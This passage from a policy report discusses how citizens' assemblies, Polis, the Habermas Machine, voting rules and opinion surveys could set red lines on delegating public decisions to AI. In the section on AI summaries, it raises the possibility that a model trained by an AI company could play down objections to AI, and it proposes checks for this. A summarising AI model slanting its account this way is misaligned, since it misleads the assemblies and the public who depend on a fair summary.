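| Decision | Check that the process was fair; combine the judgments; decide by the agreed rules; report | Compliance note, synthesis, decision record, public report |

The participants include policymakers, people affected by the system, independent experts, the system's developers, and interpreters who explain technical points and help affected people express their views. They judge whether the system expands or constrains people's freedom, meaning what they are able to do and what opportunities they have. For each area, such as health or work, they give a verdict from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables". A claimant with a long illness might say that getting a decision within an hour enables her to plan her treatment,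 but that having nobody to argue with constrains her. The log records both points, and nobody has to score them numerically.

Two features are worth copying. The rules for closing the discussion are set before anyone knows whom they will favour, and the final report records unresolved disagreements. Other features fit a red line badly. Fourie starts from a system's benefits to society, to complement assessments of its risks. A verdict on one system may not hold for the next version. Affected people volunteer in response to an open invitation, so organised groups could dominate. The developers help set the rules and take part in the decision stage. A ministry could keep the steps and documents, give the decision to members drawn by lot, and hear the developers only as witnesses. It would also have to choose a voting threshold, because the framework doesn't specify whether to decide by consensus,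 by majority or in some other way.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source program that collects opinions from far more people than could meet in one room. The organiser writes short statements, such as "A person should make every decision to refuse a benefit". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. The program then sorts participants into groups that voted alike and shows which statements won support in all of them.

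*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the organisers and the software strongly influenced the results. The organiser of a typical conversation wrote 23 statements before it opened. Organisers can also reject participants' statements, and nobody tells the participants when this happens.

The program usually favours statements that people agree with. Other things being equal, after ten votes it gives a statement that everyone supported 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposed. So "no machine may refuse a claim" and "a machine may refuse any claim" could have very different careers, even among people who would answer them consistently. (A bug switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

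The groups are less reliable than they look. Polis always sorts participants into between two and five groups. It also builds each grouping on the previous one as votes come in, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither the recalculated number nor the reported one is necessarily right. Many votes are also missing. In conversations with many statements, the typical participant answered only 15 percent of those available. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that Polis fills each gap with the average for that statement, then draws its map of opinion with a method not designed for yes-or-no data.

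In December 2024, vTaiwan, a public consultation project, used Polis on AI regulation. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people voted online, and the results guided a workshop in Taipei for 44 self-selected participants. Polis identified five opinion groups, the most it can find. The groups averaged about 20 people, and participants were not randomly selected, so the consultation was a reasonable way to discover arguments but a poor measure of public opinion.

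For an assembly on red lines, Polis is probably most useful early on, to collect statements from people outside the room. It can also identify statements that are typical of one group, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains, which would help a facilitator find objections that members haven't yet answered. Looking only for agreement could favor less relevant statements, because *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) points out that these may be the most widely approved. For example, nearly everyone agrees that officials should be polite, but that doesn't help the assembly set a red line.

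### Taiwan's assembly on online fakes

Taiwan also held an online assembly to set red lines for fakes on the internet. About 450 people met in video rooms of ten. An AI facilitator in each room kept time and showed people a transcript, how much they agreed and how their ideas might fit together. AI also helped combine the discussions into a report on the same day, which normally takes days. About 400 people then voted, and more than 85 percent supported the final policy package.

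This is an impressive result for a single day. But a vote on a package shows only that people preferred it to nothing, and a measure that most of them disliked could have passed with the rest. Assemblies on delegation should vote on each decision separately. Producing the report the same day also left little time to check it for omissions.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, goes further and writes the group's statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

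Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to hold a simulated election, with a counting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants rank the top drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements, which participants also rank. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

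The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, so the result is only weak evidence that the machine would do better than experienced facilitators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

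The criticism round seems to help. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. Tessler and colleagues checked that people weren't simply choosing whatever came last by comparing revisions from a machine that was given the criticisms with revisions from one that was not. Groups ranked the revisions made with the criticisms higher. Participants also ended up less divided after using the machine, but not after just exchanging opinions with each other.

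Critics have mostly accepted these numbers and questioned the goal. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), raises four objections. Participants contribute only four times, twice to write and twice to rank, and always alone, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. AI wrote the questions in the experiments, and the designers removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. The process has to end in an agreed statement, so a group cannot conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. Google also benefits if the public comes to see AI as helpful and asks for less regulation.

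The objection about questions is the easiest to answer, because an assembly could write its own, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges. Working alone also has advantages, since people may write privately what they wouldn't say to a table of strangers. The objection about agreement is more serious for a red line. Suppose 30 members want to ban automated refusals and ten don't. A machine built to find wording all 40 can endorse may well produce "people should stay in charge of important decisions", and a ministry that automates every refusal could claim to comply with that. A facilitator could still use the machine to collect criticisms of a draft, but members should choose the final text from versions that differ in substance.

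### When AI summarises a debate about AI

Any summary leaves things out, so whoever writes it decides which arguments the drafters will see. Giving this job to an AI model is a small delegation of the kind the assembly is debating, and some members will object on principle. Others may reasonably worry that the model's developer sells software to the ministry, or that a model trained by an AI company plays down objections to AI. There seems to be no published evidence on whether current models play down such objections when they summarise assemblies.

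An assembly could check whether a machine summarises its discussions fairly. Two people could each summarise a few of the discussions without seeing the machine's version, and members from each side could then check whether all three summaries include their best argument. Organisers could also replace "AI system" with "private contractor" throughout a transcript and have the machine summarise both versions. If the objections to contractors were longer and sharper than the same objections to AI, something would be wrong with the summary, though a few such differences could be accidental.

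Even an accurate AI summary can weaken a discussion. Chwalisz and colleagues heard from facilitators that participants lose energy when AI sorts their ideas and presents the result as "what you said". They think members lose almost nothing when AI transcribes and translates, that a first draft of a summary may be worth what members lose by not writing it themselves, and that leaving AI to do all the work of making sense of a discussion defeats the purpose. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, members received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. Some of them could hardly have followed the debate without the tool.

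Members deliberating on a red line should decide at the start what AI may do in their own sessions, and one of them should be able to see the full transcript whenever a summary looks wrong. This will give them some practical experience of the problem. If they find that they approve the AI's summaries after a quick glance, they will see that officials who check a machine's refusals may do the same.

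### Choosing the ballot

The voting method can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose an assembly of 40 has three options for refusals over missing documents. Sixteen members want a ban, 10 want a right to reach an official who can reverse the refusal, and 14 want no limit. If each member votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, the ban passes with 16 votes.

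Suppose everyone who did not pick the right to reach an official has it as their second choice. If members rank the options and the facilitator compares them in pairs, this option wins, beating the ban by 24 votes to 16 and no limit by 26 to 14. A red line that passes only because its opponents split their votes is unlikely to last, so ranking is the better method whenever there are more than two options. The organisers should choose the voting method before drafting begins, when nobody can tell which side it will help.

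### How large a majority

Different voting rules can lead to different mistakes. A simple majority is enough for most ordinary decisions. A supermajority rule requires a set share above one half, such as two thirds or 80 percent. A third rule requires support in each of several opposed groups.

| Rule in an assembly of 40 | Votes needed | Opponents who can block | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 | 20 | Adopting a limit that most of the public would reject |
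| Two thirds | 27 | 14 | Some of both dangers |
| 80 percent | 32 | 9 | Rejecting a limit that most of the public wants |
| A majority of the 10 claimants and of the 30 others | 6 and 16 | 5 claimants or 15 others | Letting a few people, or whoever defined the groups, decide |

The size of the assembly matters because 40 people are a small sample. Suppose 30 of them vote for a red line. If their votes were a random sample of those the public would cast after the same sessions, the 95 percent confidence interval for public support would be about 60 to 86 percent.

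| Votes in favour | Compatible public support |
|---|---|
| 21 of 40 | 37–67% |
| 27 of 40 | 52–80% |
| 30 of 40 | 60–86% |
| 220 of 400 | 50–60% |

In an assembly of 40, a vote of 21 to 19 is therefore almost no evidence of which side the public would take. The whole range lies above one half only when a side wins at least 27 votes, just over two thirds. An assembly of 400 could reach that point with 55 percent. So part of the case for a supermajority is that assemblies are small, and that part weakens as they grow. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because members volunteer and influence one another.

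### Agreement across opposed groups

A high overall vote can also hide a group that is strongly opposed. Polis has a measure for this, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes as a counter to the tyranny of the majority. For each group, the measure divides the number who agree plus 1 by the number who voted plus 2, to estimate the chance that a random member agrees. It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added numbers set a group's estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and matter little once many people have.

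Suppose 100 people fall into a group of 60 and a group of 40, and vote on two proposals.

| | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 54 agree: 55/62 = 0.89 | 10 agree: 11/42 = 0.26 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Proposal B | 40 agree: 41/62 = 0.66 | 26 agree: 27/42 = 0.64 | 66% | 0.43 |

The two proposals have almost the same overall support, but B scores nearly twice as high because both groups lean towards it. If A were a ban on automated refusals and the group of 40 were mostly claimants, adopting A would impose the ban on the people the assembly meant to protect.

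The measure can let a small group outweigh a much larger one. If 95 people all support a proposal and a separate group of five all oppose it, the score is 96/97 times 1/7, or about 0.14, which is lower than A's. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that protect the worst-off group, because a single very dissatisfied group can lower the quality of the whole result.

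The score also depends on how many groups there are. A proposal with 80 percent support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. If an assembly required a score of 0.5, whether the proposal passed would depend on how many groups the software had divided people into, and Gelauff's recalculation often gave a different number of groups from the one Polis had reported. Organisers could remove this effect by taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three and so on, which gives 0.8 each time.

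Deciding who the groups are is harder. Polis derives them from people's votes, so a proposal that splits the participants also helps create the groups that disagree about it. For a binding vote, it would be better to define the groups in advance by criteria anyone can examine, such as whether members have claimed a benefit. The assembly could report the Polis score as a warning sign but make the decision by a rule that lets members count the result by hand.

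### Whether a red line needs a higher bar

There are good reasons to ask for broader agreement on a red line than on an ordinary rule. An ordinary rule can allow exceptions when it turns out to do serious harm, but a red line allows none, even for the people it harms. If a ban on machine bail decisions kept 420 more people in jail, a one-vote majority would be a weak justification. A line with narrow support is also likely to be repealed after the next election, perhaps once agencies have spent money complying with it.

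One objection to requiring a supermajority is that it favours whatever is already happening. Ministries rarely need any public vote, let alone a supermajority, to start automating. Suppose an assembly requires 80 percent and 31 of 40 members vote to stop machines from refusing claims. The red line fails by one vote, and machines keep refusing claims with the support of only nine members. When deployment is rapid, this seemingly cautious rule may protect a system introduced only months earlier.

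The longer a limit lasts, the larger the majority it should require. A simple majority could impose a pause of, say, two years, and two thirds could adopt a red line with no end date. With 31 votes the line would pass outright, and with 24 the members would get a pause and vote again after more evidence had come in. This would work better than requiring 80 percent both for a ministry to automate refusals and for opponents to forbid it permanently. Most votes would fall between those two thresholds, leaving it unsettled whether the ministry could automate refusals in the meantime.

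A pause also harms people if the AI would have made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. A pause is easiest to justify while the ministry still employs them. If they have already left, a pause could leave claims unopened for months, so the members should know before they vote how long it would take to hire and train replacements.

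## What citizens' assemblies and surveys have asked for

Citizens' assemblies on AI have so far asked mainly for oversight, labelling and new regulators. But when researchers ask about particular decisions, many people say a machine should not make them. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, because assemblies have seldom had to consider decisions one by one.

### A Swiss call for limits

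The 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland made its general call for limits on autonomous decisions under the heading "AI, good servant, bad master". Members did not support AI making decisions in their place, and they asked that everyone stay free to choose whether to use it. These requests appear in the EPFL AI Center's report, in a preamble that summarises remarks members made spontaneously at the end.

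None of the 20 proposals names a decision that must stay with people. Members asked for a federal AI office, lasting research funding, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and a task force against cybercrime, among other things. The proposal closest to a red line would let each author refuse to have AI use or modify their work, but it wouldn't reserve any public decision for people. Members also proposed legislation on ethical practice, with an independent body to audit compliance. Such a law could list decisions that AI must not make, though someone else would have to write that list.

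The members' general message is also easy to weaken. The organiser's own news article, EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, reports the message as being that AI should not decide autonomously "in ways that weaken individual choice or create dependency". A benefits agency could argue that its automatic refusals do neither, and keep issuing them. That argument would be harder to make against the preamble, where the members object to AI making any decisions in their place.

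Residents probably had other concerns about AI ahead of delegation. In the survey of 734 residents before the assembly, 81 percent were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 77 percent about telling real information from AI-generated content. Biased or unfair decisions by AI worried 50 percent, the smallest share for any of the six problems listed. The most popular demand was for transparency, with 90 percent agreeing that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine. The assembly's 40 members came from the same region and chose their own topics, so they were likely to spend more time on labels than on whether AI may refuse a claim.

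### Health care in Ireland and Scotland

Between September and December 2024, IPPOSI, an Irish platform for patient organisations, science and industry, brought together a citizens' jury of 24 people to consider AI in health care. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, the jury's 25 recommendations centred on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them".

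The jury's rule against replacing people would still let the health service delegate some decisions to AI. Suppose a hospital lets AI decide which scans show no sign of cancer, and its radiologists spend the time they save on the remaining scans. The hospital has replaced nobody, but AI now decides that most patients' scans show no sign of cancer. The rule might also forbid replacing a clerk who books appointments with software, though few patients would mind.

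The jury asked for a statutory regulator to license and monitor those who use AI, and to penalise breaches. Licensing allows use under set conditions, so it is a conditional limit rather than a red line. The jury also wanted a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public, and contingency plans in case AI systems fail.

A one-day event in Edinburgh in spring 2026 had a similar result. Its 99 participants came from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, so it was a meeting of stakeholders rather than a citizens' assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they called for clarity about who is legally responsible when a clinical decision informed by AI harms a patient. That request presupposes that AI will play a part in such decisions. Taiwan's online assembly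 did support firm measures, but these concerned fakes on the internet, and its participants did not vote on delegating decisions to AI.

### Before and after deliberation

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab measures how discussion changes people's minds. In its deliberative polls, participants fill in a survey, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then fill in the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions.

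*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll that the lab ran with Meta in October 2023. The 1,545 participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, on questions such as whether a chatbot must disclose that it is one and whether users may have romantic relationships with it. None of the proposals addressed which decisions to delegate to AI, but the surveys also covered AI in general.

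| Country | Participants | "AI has a positive impact", before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants became more optimistic about some effects of chatbots, but not all. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose in all four countries, by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. Agreement that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically fell in all four, though by only 0.7 points in the United States. That fall is slightly discouraging for anyone who wants to keep decisions human in order to preserve skills.

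Some of the change may have come from using the technology rather than from any argument, because the share of participants who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the surveys. Only 9.4 percent of the people first interviewed took part, and Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the countries.

Later polls covered AI agents, which come closer to delegation because they act for the user. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in one such poll in October 2024. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks autonomously without being transparent about it. After deliberating, fewer agreed that more proactive agents were intrusive.

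Another poll, of 503 people in the United States and India, followed in November 2025, with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies as partners. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before it becomes final. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026).

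This support for oversight is compatible with a red line against machine decisions, because participants were accepting machine proposals about money and medicine. If an agent can't make a payment until the user approves it, the user still decides and the agent only recommends. The result applies poorly to decisions about benefits, though. An official facing the sixtieth refusal of the day has much less reason to read it before approving it than a user has with a payment from her own account.

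In the poll closest to the subject, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). They discussed work, health care, housing, consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy these algorithms. Because the law regulates the algorithms, an agenda built around it was better suited to comparing safeguards than to asking whether some decisions should be off limits to them.

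### Why assemblies ask for oversight

The 2025 poll on agents gives some support to the view that people prefer oversight to prohibition once they have thought about it. But nobody in these exercises had to say, for each decision on a list, whether a machine should be barred from making it even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person. The Swiss members picked their own issues, and the Irish jury's task was to advise on using AI in health care. Companies that sell AI products were partners in three of the Stanford polls.

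Large groups also tend to draft proposals that are hard to oppose, such as a label saying that a human made something. A ban on automated refusals would leave some people worse off, including applicants who would have had a faster answer, so it needs more debate than most assemblies have had time for.

The lack of red lines in the recommendations is therefore weak evidence that members would reject red lines. The Swiss preamble and the Irish jury's phrase "never replacing" suggest that many would be at least sympathetic to them. A commissioner would have to ask members to vote on specific decisions to learn how far they would support red lines.

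### Decisions people rule out in surveys

Survey researchers have been more specific. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults how best to make seven kinds of decision, from setting insurance premiums to releasing prisoners. They did so in early 2022 and again in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. These are the averages across all seven decisions:

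| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone, without AI | 18% | 26% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| AI, with a human who always checks | 30% | 26% |
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |

Baumann and colleagues combine the two middle answers as "human-AI collaboration", which makes collaboration the clear favourite, at 67 percent in 2023. For a delegation red line, it makes more sense to combine the first two answers, since in both of them a human makes the decision. By that count, 66 percent wanted a human to decide in 2023, up from 60 percent the year before. The same answers can therefore support a headline about working with AI or one about keeping it from deciding. (Neither count shows how many people would support a ban. Respondents chose the best way to decide, and someone can think a method second best without wanting to forbid it.)

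*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range, with 100 uses of AI. Each of the 589 American adults in the study rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each use received about 70 ratings and differences of a few tenths mean little.

The table below combines the two studies and lists the most rejected decisions first. Decisions that appear only in the Swiss study are placed approximately.

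| Decision made by AI | Acceptability in the US, 1–7 (Eriksson and colleagues) | Swiss who want humans alone, 2023 (Baumann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | 1.31 | – |
| Sentencing criminals, without human review | 1.85 | – |
| Releasing a prisoner | – | About 40% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | – |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | – |
| Hiring | 2.73 (without human review) | About 40% (choosing whom to interview) |
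| Ending a patient's therapy | – | About 40% |
| University admissions | 2.90 | – |
| Diagnosis | 3.10 (mental health) | Probably about 30% or less (any illness) |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | – |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | – |
| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | – |

The figure of about 40 percent that Baumann and colleagues give for all four of their high-impact decisions is too high for the Swiss entry on diagnosis. Among people with only a general education, the group most in favor of human control, 30.9 percent wanted humans alone to diagnose, so the overall average must be lower.

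The order of the American ratings fits the reasons for keeping decisions human fairly well. Nuclear launch comes first, then sentencing, while benefits decisions fall just below the neutral score of 4. Respondents did not rate organ allocation, but they were close to neutral about emergency triage, which also ranks patients by need.

Participants in the American study also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use of AI. For sentencing, 91 percent ticked "risky", 50 percent "unnatural" and 62 percent "reduces accountability". For benefits, the figures were 49, 20 and 60 percent. Concern about accountability was nearly the same in both cases, so it does little to explain why people found sentencing so much worse. Perceived risk differed far more, and a better machine could reduce that risk. Some of the opposition to AI sentencing may therefore be less firm than its score of 1.85 suggests.

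### If the machine is better

Researchers can test how firm such opposition is by asking people to suppose that the machine outperforms humans. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard did this for jobs in an October 2025 working paper, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. In their study, 2,357 American adults rated a selection of 940 occupations. They rated each occupation first with AI as it was, and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

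The public supported automating 30 percent of occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 percent with the better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, meaning the belief that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Twelve percent of occupations stayed off limits on that basis, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). That apparently leaves about 30 percent of occupations that people would not automate even with the better AI, though they don't find the idea repugnant.

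On the repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average, so the score for any single job is rough. A more important limitation is that people rated whole jobs rather than particular decisions. Athletes, for example, scored 5.52, presumably because people want to watch other people compete, and a red line on delegating decisions would not address that.

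Administrative law judges and hearing officers had one of the highest scores, 5.62. In the United States, these officials hear appeals from people refused disability benefits, among other cases. Yet the Americans surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues were nearly neutral about AI determining who is eligible for benefits. Perhaps people can tolerate a machine making the first decision as long as a human hears the appeal. That would favour a right to reach an official over a ban on automated refusals, though the comparison relies on different samples and different questions.

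Friis and Riley place fraud examiners in a "moral friction zone", where AI can do the work but people reject its use. This matches the distinction between refusing an application because a document is missing and refusing it on the grounds that the applicant lied.

The occupations that people resist automating tend to pay more, and they disproportionately employ white and female workers. A legislature that based its red lines on surveys about jobs could protect well-paid professionals while clerks lost their work. An assembly can avoid some of this by asking how a decision affects the person subject to it.

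Performance also mattered in an older experiment on weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that in 2015, 41 percent of Americans supported autonomous weapons when researchers described them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support was 61 percent when researchers described them as protecting American soldiers and more effective. Because the researchers changed both purpose and performance, performance alone may not explain the 20-point difference.

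### Objections that don't move

Other evidence suggests that opponents of AI are hard to persuade. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants did not oppose using AI, but that most of those who did said they would not change their view even if it proved beneficial. The samples were representative of Americans, and the uses studied were art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of the research, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

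This result and Friis and Riley's can both be true, though they may seem to conflict. Suppose 45 people in 100 would let a machine do a job today, and 30 of the other 55 would never change their minds. If the machine improves enough to satisfy the remaining 25, support rises to 70. A majority now supports using the machine, even though most of the original opponents still object. A red line that passes while AI is still unreliable could lose its majority in the same way.

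Opponents who say that nothing would change their minds may also be less certain than they sound. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) examined the reasons people gave for their views and found fewer appeals to principle than the opponents' firmness might suggest. Rule-based reasons, such as "human interaction is better", were most common for an AI elementary school teacher, at 30 percent, followed by an AI lawyer, at 22 percent.

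The moralization study also found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's views of all four uses, so someone who objects to AI art is likely to object to AI legal tools as well. A vote to stop machines from denying people benefits might therefore partly express a dislike of AI in general. But people do distinguish between uses. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences between the uses accounted for 37 percent of the variation in individual ratings, a large share for a survey of moral attitudes. An assembly could learn more by including decisions that seem harmless to automate. If a member wants people to make even those decisions, the others will know that she objects to AI in general and can discuss that objection.

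### Differences between and within countries

Opinions about AI vary widely between countries. Even after deliberating, 54 percent of the American participants in the 2023 Stanford poll thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 82 percent of the Brazilians. People can view AI favourably and still not want it to judge them. The most detailed surveys of particular decisions and jobs covered only Americans, and the Americans' ranking may not hold elsewhere.

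Views can differ sharply even under one national government. In Switzerland in 2022, 30 percent of French speakers and 28 percent of German speakers wanted humans alone to decide whether to end a patient's therapy. By 2023, the share had risen to 56 percent among French speakers and 32 percent among German speakers. French speakers were also less accepting of AI in decisions on loans and insurance premiums.

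The 2025 assembly drew all its members from French-speaking Switzerland, so its call to limit autonomous decisions might have been weaker if German speakers had taken part. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, hopes to extend the process to all the language regions, which would be a good test of this possibility.

The rise between 2022 and 2023 also shows that answers can depend on when a survey was done. Both Swiss surveys are now old, and respondents were told to consider existing AI and its obvious further developments, not systems that surpass human intelligence. Their answers reflect how people reacted to the arrival of ChatGPT and don't show what the Swiss would say about the much more capable systems of 2026.

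### How much depends on the wording

Some of the ranking in the table may be due to differences in wording. Eriksson and colleagues asked about AI determining criminal sentences "without human review", but their question about AI determining eligibility for benefits didn't mention review, so some participants may have pictured an official checking each case. If the question had ruled this out, the benefits score would probably have been lower than 3.59, though nobody knows by how much.

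A single survey can produce very different levels of opposition depending on the question, so campaigners and manufacturers can each quote the figure that suits them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a global online survey from 2015 in which 56 percent of respondents said that nobody should develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. 67 percent wanted an international ban on all types of them, and 85 percent said that nobody should use them for offensive purposes.

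Asking people directly whether they object on principle does not solve the problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, measured principled opposition with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who thinks the machines would shoot the wrong people can agree with that as readily as someone who would object even to a machine that made no mistakes. The study notes that its statements are less suited to detecting opposition that depends on results, and that researchers would have to vary the expected performance or civilian harm to detect it.

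Hardly any of these questions included information about the drawbacks of a ban. A respondent who says that only a human should decide whether to release prisoners might answer differently after hearing about the bail simulation, in which machine predictions kept fewer people in jail. If she still gave the same answer, it would be much better evidence for a red line.

Before convening an assembly, a ministry could cheaply test whether the public cares more about who decides than about the error rate. It could ask people whether a machine may refuse a claim for benefits, randomly giving each person one of four versions of the question. An official would review each refusal in two of the versions, and nobody would in the other two. Within each pair, the machine would make as many mistakes as officials do in one version and half as many in the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting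 a difference between 40 and 50 percent support, the ministry would need about 390 people for each version, or 1,560 in all, slightly more than in each of the Swiss surveys. If adding an official changed the answers but halving the mistakes barely did, the assembly's members would have good reason to think that the public cares more about who decides.

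## Wording a red line so that it can be applied

An assembly might vote for the red line "AI must not decide who goes to prison". Most people would know roughly what it meant, but a judge would not know whether she may consult a risk score, and the company that sold the score could truthfully say that the judge makes the decision. To make the red line usable, drafters have to settle which decisions and systems it covers, what counts as deciding, whom it binds, what exceptions it allows and how to prove compliance.

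### Which decision and which systems

Several decisions can put a person in jail or prison, or keep her there. A judge may jail a defendant before trial, a court convicts her and sets a sentence, a parole board may refuse to release her, and an official may send her back for missing an appointment. Members who were thinking of sentencing may have forgotten bail, where a ban on delegating decisions to AI could keep more people in jail. The drafters should ask the members which decisions they meant, and why. If members wanted a person to judge people's conduct, the rule has to cover conviction and sentencing. If they were worried about irreversible harm, it has to cover bail too.

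If the public wants the red line to cover every decision that puts or keeps someone in prison, the sentence becomes "No machine may decide to imprison a person, to keep a person in prison or how long a person stays there." The middle clause matters because a machine that chooses which prisoners to release also decides who stays, unless a person considers the case of everyone it does not release.

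The change from "AI" to "machine" also matters because a red line that covers only AI could miss older kinds of software. The EU's AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A points table that officials wrote by hand and a programmer typed in would probably fall outside that definition, and so would Robodebt's income averaging. But a prisoner who wants someone to answer for her sentence has the same reason to want it whichever kind of software was used.

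The word "machine" has the opposite problem, since it also covers a program that subtracts days already served from a sentence. Drafters therefore need an exception for software that does arithmetic on a sentence a judge has set. The French law of 1978 avoids this problem by describing the output, an automated profile of a person, instead of the technology, so its wording fits the models of 2026 as well as it fitted those of 1978.

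### Clarity, obviousness and universality

According to the World Economic Forum article, a red line should ideally be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply universally. The article's examples show how hard it is to meet all three criteria. Nearly everyone objects to AI that advises people on building weapons of mass destruction, but such advice is hard to define because what helps a user depends on what they intend and already know. A ban on discrimination does not apply universally because the law protects different groups in different countries.

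"No court may let software pass a prison sentence without a judge" is probably the version of the prison rule that does best on all three. It is clear, it could apply anywhere, and the Americans who rated AI sentencing without human review 1.85 out of 7 would mostly support it. But it would change little, because courts do not generally let software pass sentences alone. Some courts do consult risk scores, and reasonable people disagree about whether they should. So the closer drafters bring the line to what courts do, the less obvious it becomes that everything beyond it is unacceptable.

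A red line is also hard to make both clear and universal. "Prison" is clear enough within one country, but governments also lock up migrants and psychiatric patients in places with other names. "Deprive a person of liberty" covers all of these places, but it leaves unclear whether a man under curfew with an electronic tag counts. A list of institutions would be clearer, but every country would need its own, and a government could get round it by opening a new kind of institution.

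The assembly should choose any number used to define a red line. A drafter who writes, for clarity, that a machine is deciding whenever judges follow it in more than 95 percent of cases should take that figure back to the members with a few cases from either side of the line. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve vagueness about whether an AI system is safe, and that people also have to deliberate about the politics of its development and the setting in which it will operate. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a similar difficulty at a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, where participants discussed AI systems that improve other AI systems. They noted that such improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any chosen limit would be contentious.

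If one property must be given up, losing universality usually does the least harm to a rule about public decisions, because a parliament can bind only its own courts anyway. Losing clarity does far more harm, because judges and officials who cannot tell what a rule forbids will tend to choose whichever reading lets them carry on as before.

### When a score is already the decision

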